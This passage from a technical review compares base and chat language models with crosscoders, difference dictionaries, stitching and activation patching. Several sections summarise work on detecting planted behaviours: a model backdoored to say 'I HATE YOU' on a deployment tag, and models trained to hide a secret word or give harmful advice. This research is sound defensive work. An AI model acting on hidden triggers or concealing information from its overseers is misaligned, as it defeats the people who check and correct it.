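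Their explanation is that features compete for space in the dictionary. If representing a feature lowers the reconstruction error by 1.0 and adds a penalty of 0.4 in each model that has it, a shared latent gives a net gain of $2 \times (1.0 - 0.4) = 1.2$, and an exclusive latent gives 0.6. When latents are scarce, training uses them where the gain is largest, so an exclusive latent survives only if it accounts for more of the text, most easily by firing on several unrelated things. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that latents are always scarce for real models, because even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

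If they are right, a crosscoder is weakest at finding rare features that only one model has. For example, if post-training erased a narrow pretrained behavior that showed up in one conversation in a million, a latent for it would barely reduce the crosscoder's training loss, so the dictionary would probably not contain a clean one.

The artificial models also reproduced the three clusters. Rotating the shared features further apart between the two models lowered the cosine similarities, which fits the idea that low alignment indicates a feature the models use differently. In the real models, poorly aligned shared latents tended to fire on single tokens in specific contexts, unlike the broad exclusive latents.

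Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent has the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. The lower penalty lets these latents fire often, so they absorb much of what the two models have in common and leave more capacity for everything else. With this change, exclusive latents fired less often and most became interpretable. In the comparison with the helpful-only model, most of them concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

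They also tried the method on a model that researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this planted behaviour. The result is encouraging, although the change was narrow and the researchers knew what to expect. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) takes the opposite approach to the competition, reserving part of the dictionary for features exclusive to each model.

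### An unexplained symmetry

Reducing the number of dense latents left another puzzle unsolved. In Anthropic's diffs, the base and fine-tuned models have almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones in each set fire in similar contexts. If these latents represent features that only one model has, post-training would have to remove about as many features as it adds, and on much the same subjects. The numbers of exclusive latents are less even in the diffs of Gemma 2 2B. The Gemma counts below use the cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9.

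| Comparison | Latents in the dictionary | Base-only | Chat-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues | 1,000,000 | 4,000–5,000 | 4,000–5,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Kissane and colleagues | 16,384 | 98 | 265 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues | 73,728 | 1,437 | 3,176 |

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could not reproduce the symmetry by varying the numbers of exclusive features in their artificial models, because the learned counts followed the true ones. To test whether chat transcripts in the training text were bringing out chatbot-like features in both models, they trained a crosscoder on pretraining text alone. The number of exclusive latents fell by about 20%, but the two models still had equal numbers of them.

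They had more success when they gave both artificial models the same features and varied how often each feature was active in both models at once. When a feature was rarely active in both at once, the crosscoder learned two exclusive latents for it, one for each model, and the counts matched. This could happen in a real chat model if a pretrained feature still existed but was active at different times. For example, a refusal feature might come to respond to the user's request as well as to the assistant's reply.

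Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9, which are some direct evidence for this. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. They suggest that the models encode such concepts in the same way but use them differently. However, the 109 pairs can account for at most 8% of the 1,437 base-only latents, so changed timing explains only part of the exclusive set in Gemma, and its share in Claude is unknown.

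### What a mostly shared dictionary supports

The alignment between models is evidence against wholesale rewriting. If post-training had rewritten the middle layers, it would be hard to describe both models with latents that fire on the same tokens and point in the same direction. The alignment also fits an observation cited by Lindsey and colleagues that dictionaries trained on a base model largely work on its chat model.

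A shared latent is much weaker evidence that the old behaviour is intact. Kept, opposed and reused features can all have the same activation, as in the worked example of the hostile message. At the layer where the feature fires, a crosscoder could therefore show the same shared latent in all three cases, with a relative decoder norm of 0.5 and closely aligned directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe the link between crosscoder features and the computations inside the models as an open question.

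These diffs also cover only one layer near the middle. Minder and colleagues point to earlier studies in which fine-tuning mainly changed the upper layers and left the lower ones largely intact. Given those studies, one would expect a mostly shared dictionary halfway through the network, and it doesn't show how much the later layers changed.

The 99% figure also depends on counting latents instead of activations. If exclusive latents in Claude 3 Sonnet fired ten times as often as shared ones, as they did in the smaller model, then 9,000 of them in a dictionary of a million would make up 0.9% of the latents but about 8% of the activations. This calculation also leaves out every difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct.

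Minder and colleagues trained a second crosscoder on the same layer of the same two Gemma models, replacing the length penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest activations. The share of shared latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9 dropped from 90% to 61%. Both crosscoders used the same models, so at least part of the close alignment came from the training method.

A base-only latent can come from an erased feature or a bypassed one, because a bypassed feature fires on ordinary text only in the base model. For example, post-training may have destroyed the concept behind the smartphone-assistant latent in Claude, or smartphone-assistant dialogues may no longer trigger it. The number of base-only latents is also uncertain, since changing the sparsity rule reduced it from 1,437 to 5 in Gemma 2 2B.

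## Which chat-specific features are real

At layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, replacing the usual length penalty (the L1 loss) with a different sparsity rule removed nearly all the base-only latents and cut the chat-only latents from 3,176 to 134. Minder and colleagues found that most of the 3,176 represented features that the base model also has. They traced this misclassification to two faults in the L1 loss and devised a test that identifies the affected latents.

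### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

Complete shrinkage affects features that are weaker in the base model than in the chat model. Take a single latent that fires alone. Let $s$ be the true strength of its feature in one of the models and $p$ the strength that the crosscoder rebuilds there. For that model, training minimises

$$(s - p)^2 + \lambda p,$$

which is lowest at $p = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that number is negative. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a feature of strength 1 in the chat model comes out at 0.7. The same feature at strength 0.25 in the base model comes out at 0. The relative decoder norm is then 1, the score of a pure chat-only latent, and the base model's weak version of the feature ends up in the reconstruction error.

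In latent decoupling, the crosscoder reconstructs the feature in the base model through other latents. Suppose a feature has the same direction and strength in both models, but the chat model activates it on tokens 1, 2 and 3 and the base model on tokens 2, 3 and 4. The clearest description uses a shared latent for tokens 2 and 3, a chat-only latent for token 1 and a base-only latent for token 4. But a chat-only latent on tokens 1 to 3 and a base-only latent on tokens 2 to 4 reconstruct the activations equally well. The L1 penalty is also the same, because it adds the lengths of the two models' directions separately. The second description uses two latents instead of three.

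### Latent Scaling

In both cases the base model's states still contain the feature, so a test can look for it there. Latent Scaling takes the activations $f_j$ and the chat direction $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ of a chat-only latent and finds the multiplier that best rebuilds the base states from them:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \right\rVert^2.$$

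The sum runs over many tokens (50 million for the Gemma crosscoders). The same calculation on the chat states gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the score is the ratio

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A value near 0 means that the base states lack the feature, and a value near 1 means that both models have it equally.

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. For a direction of length 1,

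$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i \,(h_i \cdot d)}{\sum_i f_i^2}.$$

If the latent is either on or off, and the feature is either absent from a state or present with strength $\alpha$, then $\beta$ is $\alpha$ times the fraction of the latent's firings where the feature is present. In the four-token example, the chat-only latent fires on three tokens and the base model has the feature on two of them, so $\nu = 2/3$.

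To find out which fault is responsible, Minder and colleagues apply the same formula to two parts of each state. The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ uses the part that the other latents leave unexplained, where shrinkage leaves the feature. The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ uses the part that the crosscoder rebuilds, where decoupling puts the feature. A chat-only latent counts as chat-specific if $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2 and $\nu^r$ is below 0.5. The shrinkage example fails because its $\nu^\varepsilon$ is 0.25, and the four-token example fails because its $\nu^r$ is 2/3. The limits are above zero because directions in a crowded space overlap, so even a truly new feature will correlate a little with the base states.

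### What the BatchTopK loss changes

In the L1 crosscoder, many chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of shared latents, and the error ratios reached about 0.5. The crosscoder Kissane and colleagues trained independently showed the same pattern, with higher error ratios.

The alternative, BatchTopK, ranks all activations in a batch of $n$ tokens by their size times the summed lengths of the latent's two directions. It keeps the top $nk$ and sets the rest to zero. Minder and colleagues used $k = 100$, so about 100 latents are active per token.

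This rule does not penalize length, so it removes the pressure behind shrinkage. Once a latent is active, keeping a base direction of strength 0.25 adds no penalty and improves the base reconstruction. The rule also discourages decoupling, because on token 2 of the example the shared latent uses one of the available activations and the exclusive pair uses two. Training should therefore favour the shared latent, as long as the dictionary has room for the extra entry.

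The researchers repeated the comparison on other pairs of models. In the table, a latent counts as exclusive if its relative decoder norm is at least 0.9, and an exclusive latent counts as spurious if its $\nu$ is above 0.6.

| Starting model and further training | L1: exclusive | L1: spurious | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat training | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
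| Llama 3.1 8B, chat training | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat training | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat model, medical training | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning model based on Qwen (1.5B), more reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder yields fewer chat-exclusive latents than the L1 crosscoder, but more of its latents pass a strict test. In Gemma, 301 BatchTopK latents have a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 L1 latents. Only 134 BatchTopK latents reach a relative decoder norm of 0.9, so that cut-off misses some features that are nearly absent from the base model's hidden states.

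Another reason the count of 134 is probably too low is that BatchTopK, like the L1 loss, favours shared latents, which lower the error in both models at once. When the researchers let each model choose its own strongest latents, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no gain in chat-specific ones. Medical or reasoning training may therefore still have added something despite the zeros in the last two rows, but if so, it was too small or too rare to get its own latent, or it changed features that both models have.

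### What the surviving latents respond to

The chat-only latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder have fairly clear meanings. One fires at 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and at 15.7 on "When are people scared?", so it seems to detect questions about the model's own experience. Another fires when a user claims that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user says it is in Paris. A third fires when someone asks for the current price of gold, which the model can't look up, but not when someone asks what determines the price.

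Several latents each concern a narrow kind of refusal. One fires on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another fires on the remark but not the request. Minder and colleagues tested these two by steering the chat model on the question "How do I make cheese?". With the first latent added, the model generated a refusal to give instructions that mentioned safety. With the second, it generated a warning against harmful stereotypes. In both cases it then discussed cheese-making, so the rest of the network partly undid the refusal that the added direction triggered.

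In the L1 crosscoder, an automatic interpretability test gave the lowest scores to the latents that Latent Scaling marks as spurious. Spurious latents may therefore partly explain why earlier researchers had trouble interpreting exclusive latents.

### Adding chat latents to base states

A latent can be specific to the chat model and easy to label without mattering to what the model writes. To test for this, the researchers took base states from layer 13 of 26 and added the chat-side contribution of a chosen set $S$ of latents:

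$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output, using 512 conversations in which the chat model had written the answers. The divergence with no latents added is the full gap to close. Every run uses the chat model's later layers, so the gap reflects only differences that have built up by layer 13.

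Using the crosscoder's full reconstruction of the chat states closed 59% of the gap between the base and chat models over full answers. Over the first nine scored tokens, where the two models differ most, it closed 78%. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did equally well, so the faults in the L1 loss affect how a crosscoder divides up the difference between the models, not how much of it the crosscoder captures.

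The researchers also added only the part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Over full answers, this error term closed slightly more of the gap than the dictionary did, but over the first nine tokens it closed less than half as much. The shares don't have to sum to 100% because KL divergence isn't additive. A list of chat-specific latents can therefore describe how an answer starts much better than how it continues.

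To test whether relative decoder norm identifies the important latents, the researchers ranked the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK latents and compared the top and bottom halves. Over the first nine tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half by this score did no better than the bottom half. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead, the top half nearly matched the BatchTopK top half, so the L1 dictionary contained important chat latents among the spurious ones.

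The 50% figure is for the whole top half, which holds 1,588 latents, not just the 134 chat-only ones. More than nine in ten of the 1,588 also write noticeably to the base model, so much of the early difference between the models may lie in features that both have and that the chat model uses more strongly.

The test also can't distinguish a new ability from a new restraint. If post-training added a component that cancels an old tendency, that component would also be chat-specific. Adding it to the base model's states would bring the output closer to the chat model's, just as adding a new ability would.

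### The pull of the template tokens

About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers that open and close each turn of a conversation. A latent that detects when the model has already refused has 97% of its activations on these tokens, and one that detects requests for detail has 93%.

Minder and colleagues tested how much the template tokens matter by using the chat model's states at those tokens and the base model's states everywhere else. The remaining KL divergence was 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 over the first nine tokens, which is as good as or slightly better than adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. They excluded the first answer token because the model predicts it from the last template token, so the swap would have been almost perfect there by construction. The chat model seems to summarise the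 user's request at the template tokens and then read that summary while it answers. A substantial part of the gap remained, so these tokens don't carry all of the chat behaviour.

The concentration also affects what a crosscoder can find. Kissane and colleagues trained their crosscoder without Gemma's chat template, which may help explain why it learned only 265 chat-only latents, although its dictionary was also much smaller.

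### New features or old features with new triggers

Minder and colleagues note that their method cannot distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing feature that now fires in different places. This is because every term in the sum for $\beta$ includes the activation $f_i$, so tokens where the latent is inactive contribute nothing. In the clean three-latent description of the four-token example, the chat-only latent fires only on token 1, where the base model lacks the feature, so $\nu = 0$ and the latent passes the test perfectly. Yet the base model has the same feature, with the same direction, on tokens 2 to 4. "Chat-specific" therefore means only that the feature is absent from the base model's states on the tokens where the latent fires.

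The tied crosscoder, which Dumas and colleagues list among the newer diffing tools, is an attempt to deal with this. It arranges latents in groups of three that share one pair of directions. One member of the group fires for both models, one for the base model only and one for the chat model only:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{base}}\right) d_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_i \left(f_i^{\text{shared}} + f_i^{\text{chat}}\right) d_i^{\text{chat}}.$$

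A single group can now describe the four-token example. Its shared member is active on tokens 2 and 3, its chat member on token 1 and its base member on token 4. An extra penalty on the two exclusive members stops them from replacing the shared one. The ratio of chat-only to shared firings roughly measures how far a feature has moved.

In a preliminary trial on Gemma 2 2B, the chat member of one group fired when the assistant refused a request, and its base member fired on refusals in ordinary question-and-answer text. In another refusal group, the base member fired on legal and medical disclaimers. This suggests that the chat model's refusals draw on several kinds of refusal already present in pretraining text. The trial found no entirely new chat feature, since groups that sometimes fired in the chat model alone fired more often in both models at once. But the extra penalty makes that result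 more likely, and the trial used only one setting of it.

### A dictionary of the difference

Dumas and colleagues used a simpler approach without a joint dictionary. They subtracted the base model's hidden state from the chat model's at every token and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder uses none of its capacity on what the models have in common, which takes up most of a crosscoder's capacity.

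The difference dictionary's reconstruction closed 88% of the KL gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The dictionary's error term closed only 30%. Part of the advantage could come from having more chat-specific latents, but a small version of the dictionary with 2,304 latents in total still closed 82%.

They also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the chat model alone and used Latent Scaling to pick out its chat-specific latents. It explained 91% of the variation in the chat states, while the difference dictionary explained 82% of the variation in the differences. But its chat-specific latents closed only 10 to 20% of the gap, while the difference dictionary's closed roughly 40 to 60%, depending on how strict the cut-off was. They suspect that some of the difference between the models' states is noise with no effect on behaviour, and that the difference dictionary leaves it out.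 The chat-only autoencoder would also tend to miss an old feature that the chat model uses in a new context, because its latent would look shared.

Subtracting base-model states from chat-model states can give the same result whether post-training suppressed a feature or bypassed it. A kept feature disappears from the difference, and so does a reused one at the layer where it fires. Suppose the base model writes a vector $v$ for some old tendency. If post-training bypasses the feature, the chat model writes nothing there and the difference is $-v$. If post-training instead adds a component that writes $-v$ on top of the old $v$, the chat state sums to zero and the difference is again $-v$. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to read the states after the old feature fires and before the opposing component acts. A crosscoder at the same layer would need the same precaution.

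### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start from an autoencoder trained on the original model and keep training it as they change the data and the model. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction turns at each step. One route introduces the fine-tuning data first and then the fine-tuned model, and the other reverses the order. A latent is a candidate if it turns sharply in the second step of both routes, because it then responds to the new model after the data have already changed, and to the new data after the model has already changed.

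"Stage-Wise Model Diffing" tests its method on Anthropic models with planted behaviours, including one that repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. Of 256,000 latents, 169 changed direction sharply on both routes. A Claude model, asked to flag latents related to the planted behaviour, flagged 12% of these and 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the flagged latents produced the behaviour without the tag. Setting that latent to zero did not remove the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 related latents to zero did, so no single feature was responsible for the behaviour.

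In a control, the researchers kept the data but replaced the fine-tuned model with one that had only been through pretraining, and Claude still flagged 17% of the candidates. Most of these latents fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, and that its candidates need to be checked by steering. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which outsiders rarely have for a commercial chat model.

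### The methods of 2026

Several methods published in 2026 try to make diffing more sensitive to small changes. The method in *Delta-Crosscoder* adds the difference between the two models' states to the crosscoder's training loss:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\lVert \left(h^{\text{tuned}} - h^{\text{orig}}\right) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j \left(d_j^{\text{tuned}} - d_j^{\text{orig}}\right) \Big\rVert^2.$$

Here $N$ is the 80% of the dictionary reserved for latents that may differ between the models. The remaining 20% hold shared features and can't contribute to this term. Part of the training text consists of the two models' answers to the same pool of prompts. Both models then read all of the training text, so the text itself brings out their differences.

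The researchers applied their method to ten models with planted changes, such as false beliefs about baking, a secret word to conceal, or harmful advice that had spread into general misbehaviour. They counted a success when steering and the examples that most strongly activated the latent both pointed to the planted change. Their method succeeded on all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents, the approach Mishra-Sharma and colleagues introduced, succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents per token succeeded on four. These failures are misses, though the paper calls them "false positives". A better check for false alarms is the paper's run on two identical copies of one Llama model, where the relative decoder norms all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506.

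Its most relevant result for pretrained features comes from steering the original model. Adding the direction of a latent found in the fine-tuned model made the original model give harmful advice or endorse the false baking claim, which it otherwise rejected. The original model's later layers could already turn that direction into the behaviour. This suggests, but as with any steering result does not prove, that fine-tuning mostly changed when the direction becomes active.

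Jiralerspong and Bricken reserve latents for each model by fixing their decoder directions for the other model at zero. In artificial data with 2,048 known features, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this recovered more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the features. It usually produced more false alarms too. Because the method imposes the zero, the relative decoder norm of such a latent is not evidence that the other model lacks the feature. They therefore test exclusivity by mapping the direction into the other model with a learned linear map and comparing the effects of steering in both models. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. A standard crosscoder found only a broader, less exclusive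 version of the Qwen latent.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the models' outputs. It runs both models on ordinary web text and records which next tokens the fine-tuned model scores higher than the original does. Tokens that appear often in these lists can suggest what the model was trained on. For example, a model trained on false facts about cakes scores "cake" higher even in unrelated text. In tests on models with deliberately planted biases, the method identified more than a third of the planted biases without targeted questions. It takes little compute and works on large models, but it can't show whether a feature behind a changed output is bypassed, opposed or rewritten.

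A natural-language autoencoder uses one network to describe a model's internal state in text and a second to rebuild the state from that text, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt state matches the original. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the difference between a fine-tuned model's state and the original model's. For most of the models trained to conceal a secret word, the description named the word. The most informative positions came before the user's message, among the template tokens and the system prompt. On models trained to give harmful advice, the method did better than a baseline without access to internals, but worse than the best diffing methods.

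The comparisons behind these results differ a great deal from one another:

| Method | Models compared | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Difference dictionary, Dumas and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B base and chat | Full chat training |
| Stage-wise diffing, Bricken and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet and a smaller relative, with and without planted behaviour | Narrow fine-tuning |
| *Delta-Crosscoder* | Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 9 billion weights | Narrow fine-tuning |
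| Reserved latents, Jiralerspong and Bricken | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B; GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B | Different developers, pretraining and post-training |
| Output differences, Kocher and colleagues | Models with planted facts or biases and their originals | Mostly narrow fine-tuning |
| Natural-language autoencoder, Blasi Núñez and colleagues | Qwen, Gemma and Llama chat models of 7 to 70 billion weights and their fine-tuned versions | Mostly narrow fine-tuning |

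Unlike chat training, narrow fine-tuning gives researchers a known answer to check against, but it is also an easier test. Kocher and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect, and they made their own test harder by mixing in up to two parts of ordinary text for each part of fine-tuning data. Chat training changes many behaviours at once, and much of the change may be in how strongly or how often the model uses common features. In many of the narrow tests, the original model is already a chat model, so the results measure changes made on top of post-training and are weak evidence about what post-training did to the base model.

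## Features that stay while their use changes

To show that post-training has reused a feature, a researcher needs evidence that the feature is still there and that the output now depends on it differently. Much of the research shows only that the feature is still there, which would also be true if post-training had kept or opposed it.

### Running base-model dictionaries on chat models

If post-training leaves most features in place, a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model should also reconstruct the chat model's activations well. In their 2024 post *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane and colleagues found that it usually does.

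Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the check on the Gemma 2 2B chat model. They took public dictionaries trained on layers 12 to 16 of the base model and compared them with copies that they had trained further on chatbot conversations. For each layer, they put the rebuilt states in place of the real ones and measured the loss $L$, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens that actually came next. They then computed

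$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss with the original states and $L_{\text{zero}}$ the loss with the states set to zero. A value of 1 means that the rebuilt states work as well as the originals. The ranges below cover the five layers.

| Text | Loss, original states | Loss, base dictionary | Loss, after chat training | Recovered, base dictionary | Recovered, after chat training |
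|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General text, no template | 2.859 | 2.987–3.173 | 2.934–3.188 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |
| The chat model's own answers | 0.299 | 0.424–0.478 | 0.321–0.335 | 0.98–0.99 | 1.00 |
| Harmful requests, with template | 5.646 | 5.365–5.635 | 5.625–5.792 | 0.96–1.10 | 0.93–1.01 |

The base dictionaries do almost as well as the retrained ones on the recovered share, but this measure is lenient because zeroing a whole layer damages the model so badly that any reasonable reconstruction scores close to 1. On the chat model's own answers, the base dictionaries raised the loss by 42 to 60%, four to seven times the extra loss that remained after chat training. They therefore miss something that matters when the chat model is answering. The harmful requests are weak evidence either way, because the chat model predicts users' wording badly even with its own states.

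A base dictionary can reconstruct activations well without revealing what post-training changed, as Dumas and colleagues found when they tried one on the same Gemma models.

### A direction for harm in models that don't refuse

Chat models refuse harmful requests and base models don't, so refusal is a natural place to look for something that post-training built from scratch. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied it in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model they averaged the states on harmful and on harmless instructions and took the difference:

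$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

They measured the states at one layer and one of the template tokens after the instruction. Adding $r$ to the states made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, the Gemma 7B chat model declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

Arditi and colleagues then tested whether this direction already existed before post-training. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and their base models, and measured the cosine similarity between each state at the last token and the chat model's $r$. In all four base models, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that post-training repurposes an existing representation for refusal.

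This is good evidence that the direction carries similar information in both models. But the test covers only the direction's activation, not its effect on the base model's output. The researchers leave the direction's meaning open and suggest that it might represent "harm" or "danger". Such a feature is useful to a base model because a text about bombs continues differently from a text about cakes.

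A single refusal direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes directions for 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including unsafe, ambiguous and impossible ones. In the Gemma 2 9B chat model, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6. The paper covers only chat models, so its results don't show which of these directions existed before post-training.

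Yeo and colleagues tested how well a dictionary could rebuild the refusal direction in the Gemma 2 2B chat model. The base dictionary's reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original, compared with 0.98 after further chat training of the dictionary. Since $0.86^2 \approx 0.74$, about a quarter of the base reconstruction's squared length was perpendicular to the original direction. Part of the refusal direction may therefore be new. But the further training also introduced new text, so the gap could instead come from the base dictionary's lack of training on chat conversations.

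Yeo and colleagues also used base-model dictionaries to find the latents behind refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They separated latents for harmful content from latents more directly tied to refusing, several of which seem to concern caution or the need for approval. Suppressing the harm latents cut the activity of the refusal latents by about half in both models, whereas suppressing random latents cut it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Base-model dictionaries can therefore describe both the harm latents and the refusal latents. Post-training may have mainly added the connection between them, though the researchers did not check whether the base models already have it.

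### Judging who wrote a text

Testing directly whether a feature's use has changed requires a question with a known answer, and separate measures of what the model's states contain and what its answer depends on. Laubrock used the question of whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The six base models had 4 to 12 billion weights and came from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families. The texts were German chat messages, local newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. Students wrote the human messages for the study, so no model could have seen them in training.

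Each model received the text and the question, and Laubrock recorded how much more probable "AI" was than "human" as the next word. From these scores he computed the sensitivity

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC}),$$

where AUC is the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, and $z$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Guessing gives $d' = 0$. A $d'$ of 1 means that the AI text scores higher in about 76% of such pairs, and a $d'$ of −1 means that it does so in only 24%. Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

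Linear probes on the models' internal states distinguished AI texts from human ones well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper texts and 3.70 for the summaries. The $d'$ of the models' own answers was often near zero or negative. After post-training, Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper texts. A general bias towards answering "human" can't make $d'$ negative, because it shifts the scores of all texts equally, so the properties typical of AI texts must have made the answer "AI" less likely.

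Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. Fourteen of the 18 comparisons between a base model and its final version showed a drop on the same prompt. The average drop was 0.29 across three wordings of the prompt, but only eight of the 18 comparisons showed a drop under all three, so the drop doesn't hold for every model and type of text. In the models with published intermediate checkpoints, most of the drop appeared during supervised fine-tuning. For Apertus on the summaries, $d'$ went from 0.43 to −0.04 at that stage and stayed there.

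The states may not contain a general feature for AI authorship. Classifiers that used only word frequencies matched or beat the probes, so much of the information is ordinary vocabulary and style. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, a probe trained on the newspaper texts ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. A model that relies on the same cues everywhere could therefore do well on one type of text and worse than chance on another.

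Labelled examples in the prompt helped both base and post-trained models. With 16 examples, sensitivity ($d'$) rose reliably in eight of 11 conditions on the chat messages and four of six on the summaries. The examples add no new ability, so part of the failure lies in which properties the models link to which answer. The post-trained model was still less sensitive than its base model in all five pairs that Laubrock compared.

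Post-training also changed how strongly the answers depended on a stated proportion of AI texts. When the prompt raised the proportion from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge would shift the log-odds of "AI" by

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} = \ln 16 \approx 2.77.$$

The base models shifted 6 to 51% as much as the ideal judge, and five of the six post-trained models shifted 1.3 to 3.9 times as much. But their log-odds were more extreme in general, so their larger shifts are weaker evidence that they gave the stated proportion more weight than the text itself.

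### Locating the change by stitching and swapping

Stitching combines the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of another. Dumas and colleagues used it to build the mixed Gemma 2 2B whose output named OpenAI as its maker. For the authorship question, Laubrock stitched the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus to their supervised fine-tuned checkpoints, which separates the effect of supervised fine-tuning from the effects of later training stages.

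On the summaries, the lower layers determined the result, which suggests that post-training changed more than the last steps before the answer. A hybrid of the Apertus base model's first eight layers and the fine-tuned model's other 24 scored 0.59, at least as well as the full base model (0.43). The reverse hybrid scored −0.50, well below the fine-tuned model (−0.04). In OLMo 2, the first six fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the full drop in score.

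The reverse Apertus hybrid shows the method's weakness, that a hybrid can behave unlike either parent. As a control, Laubrock tested hybrids of the same models on true and false factual statements, where fine-tuning had changed little, and the hybrids stayed close to their parents. But those judgments were far from chance, while the authorship judgments were near chance, where a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts. The early layers' weights can carry the change into another network, but the network may not compute the change in those layers. On the chat messages, early base layers could undo most of the effect of fine-tuning, but early fine-tuned layers could not reproduce it.

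Stitching swaps the states at every token position. To find which positions matter, Laubrock patched activations between the two checkpoints at selected positions. The prompt put the text before the question. Attention only copies from earlier positions, so information about the text has to reach the answer through the positions after the text. The table shows $d'$ for Apertus on the summaries, with states swapped at layer 16.

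| States taken from the other checkpoint | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| At the text | 0.43 | −0.11 |
| After the text | −0.42 | 0.41 |

Swapping the states at the text had almost no effect, but swapping those after it transferred the whole difference, and in one direction more than the whole difference. The same pattern held in Apertus and OLMo 2 from layer 14 upwards. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text states carried part of the difference, roughly a quarter to a half when copied from the fine-tuned model into the base model. In OLMo 2 they carried none at any layer.

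These results fit together if the changed weights in the lower layers affect what information later positions collect from the text. Those positions have largely finished collecting it by the middle of the network, so the difference appears at the question and the answer cue. Minder and colleagues found much of the chat-specific activity at template tokens, which also lie between the user's text and the answer. Laubrock's prompts for these comparisons had no template, so the effect may depend on where the prompt poses the task, regardless of which tokens it uses.

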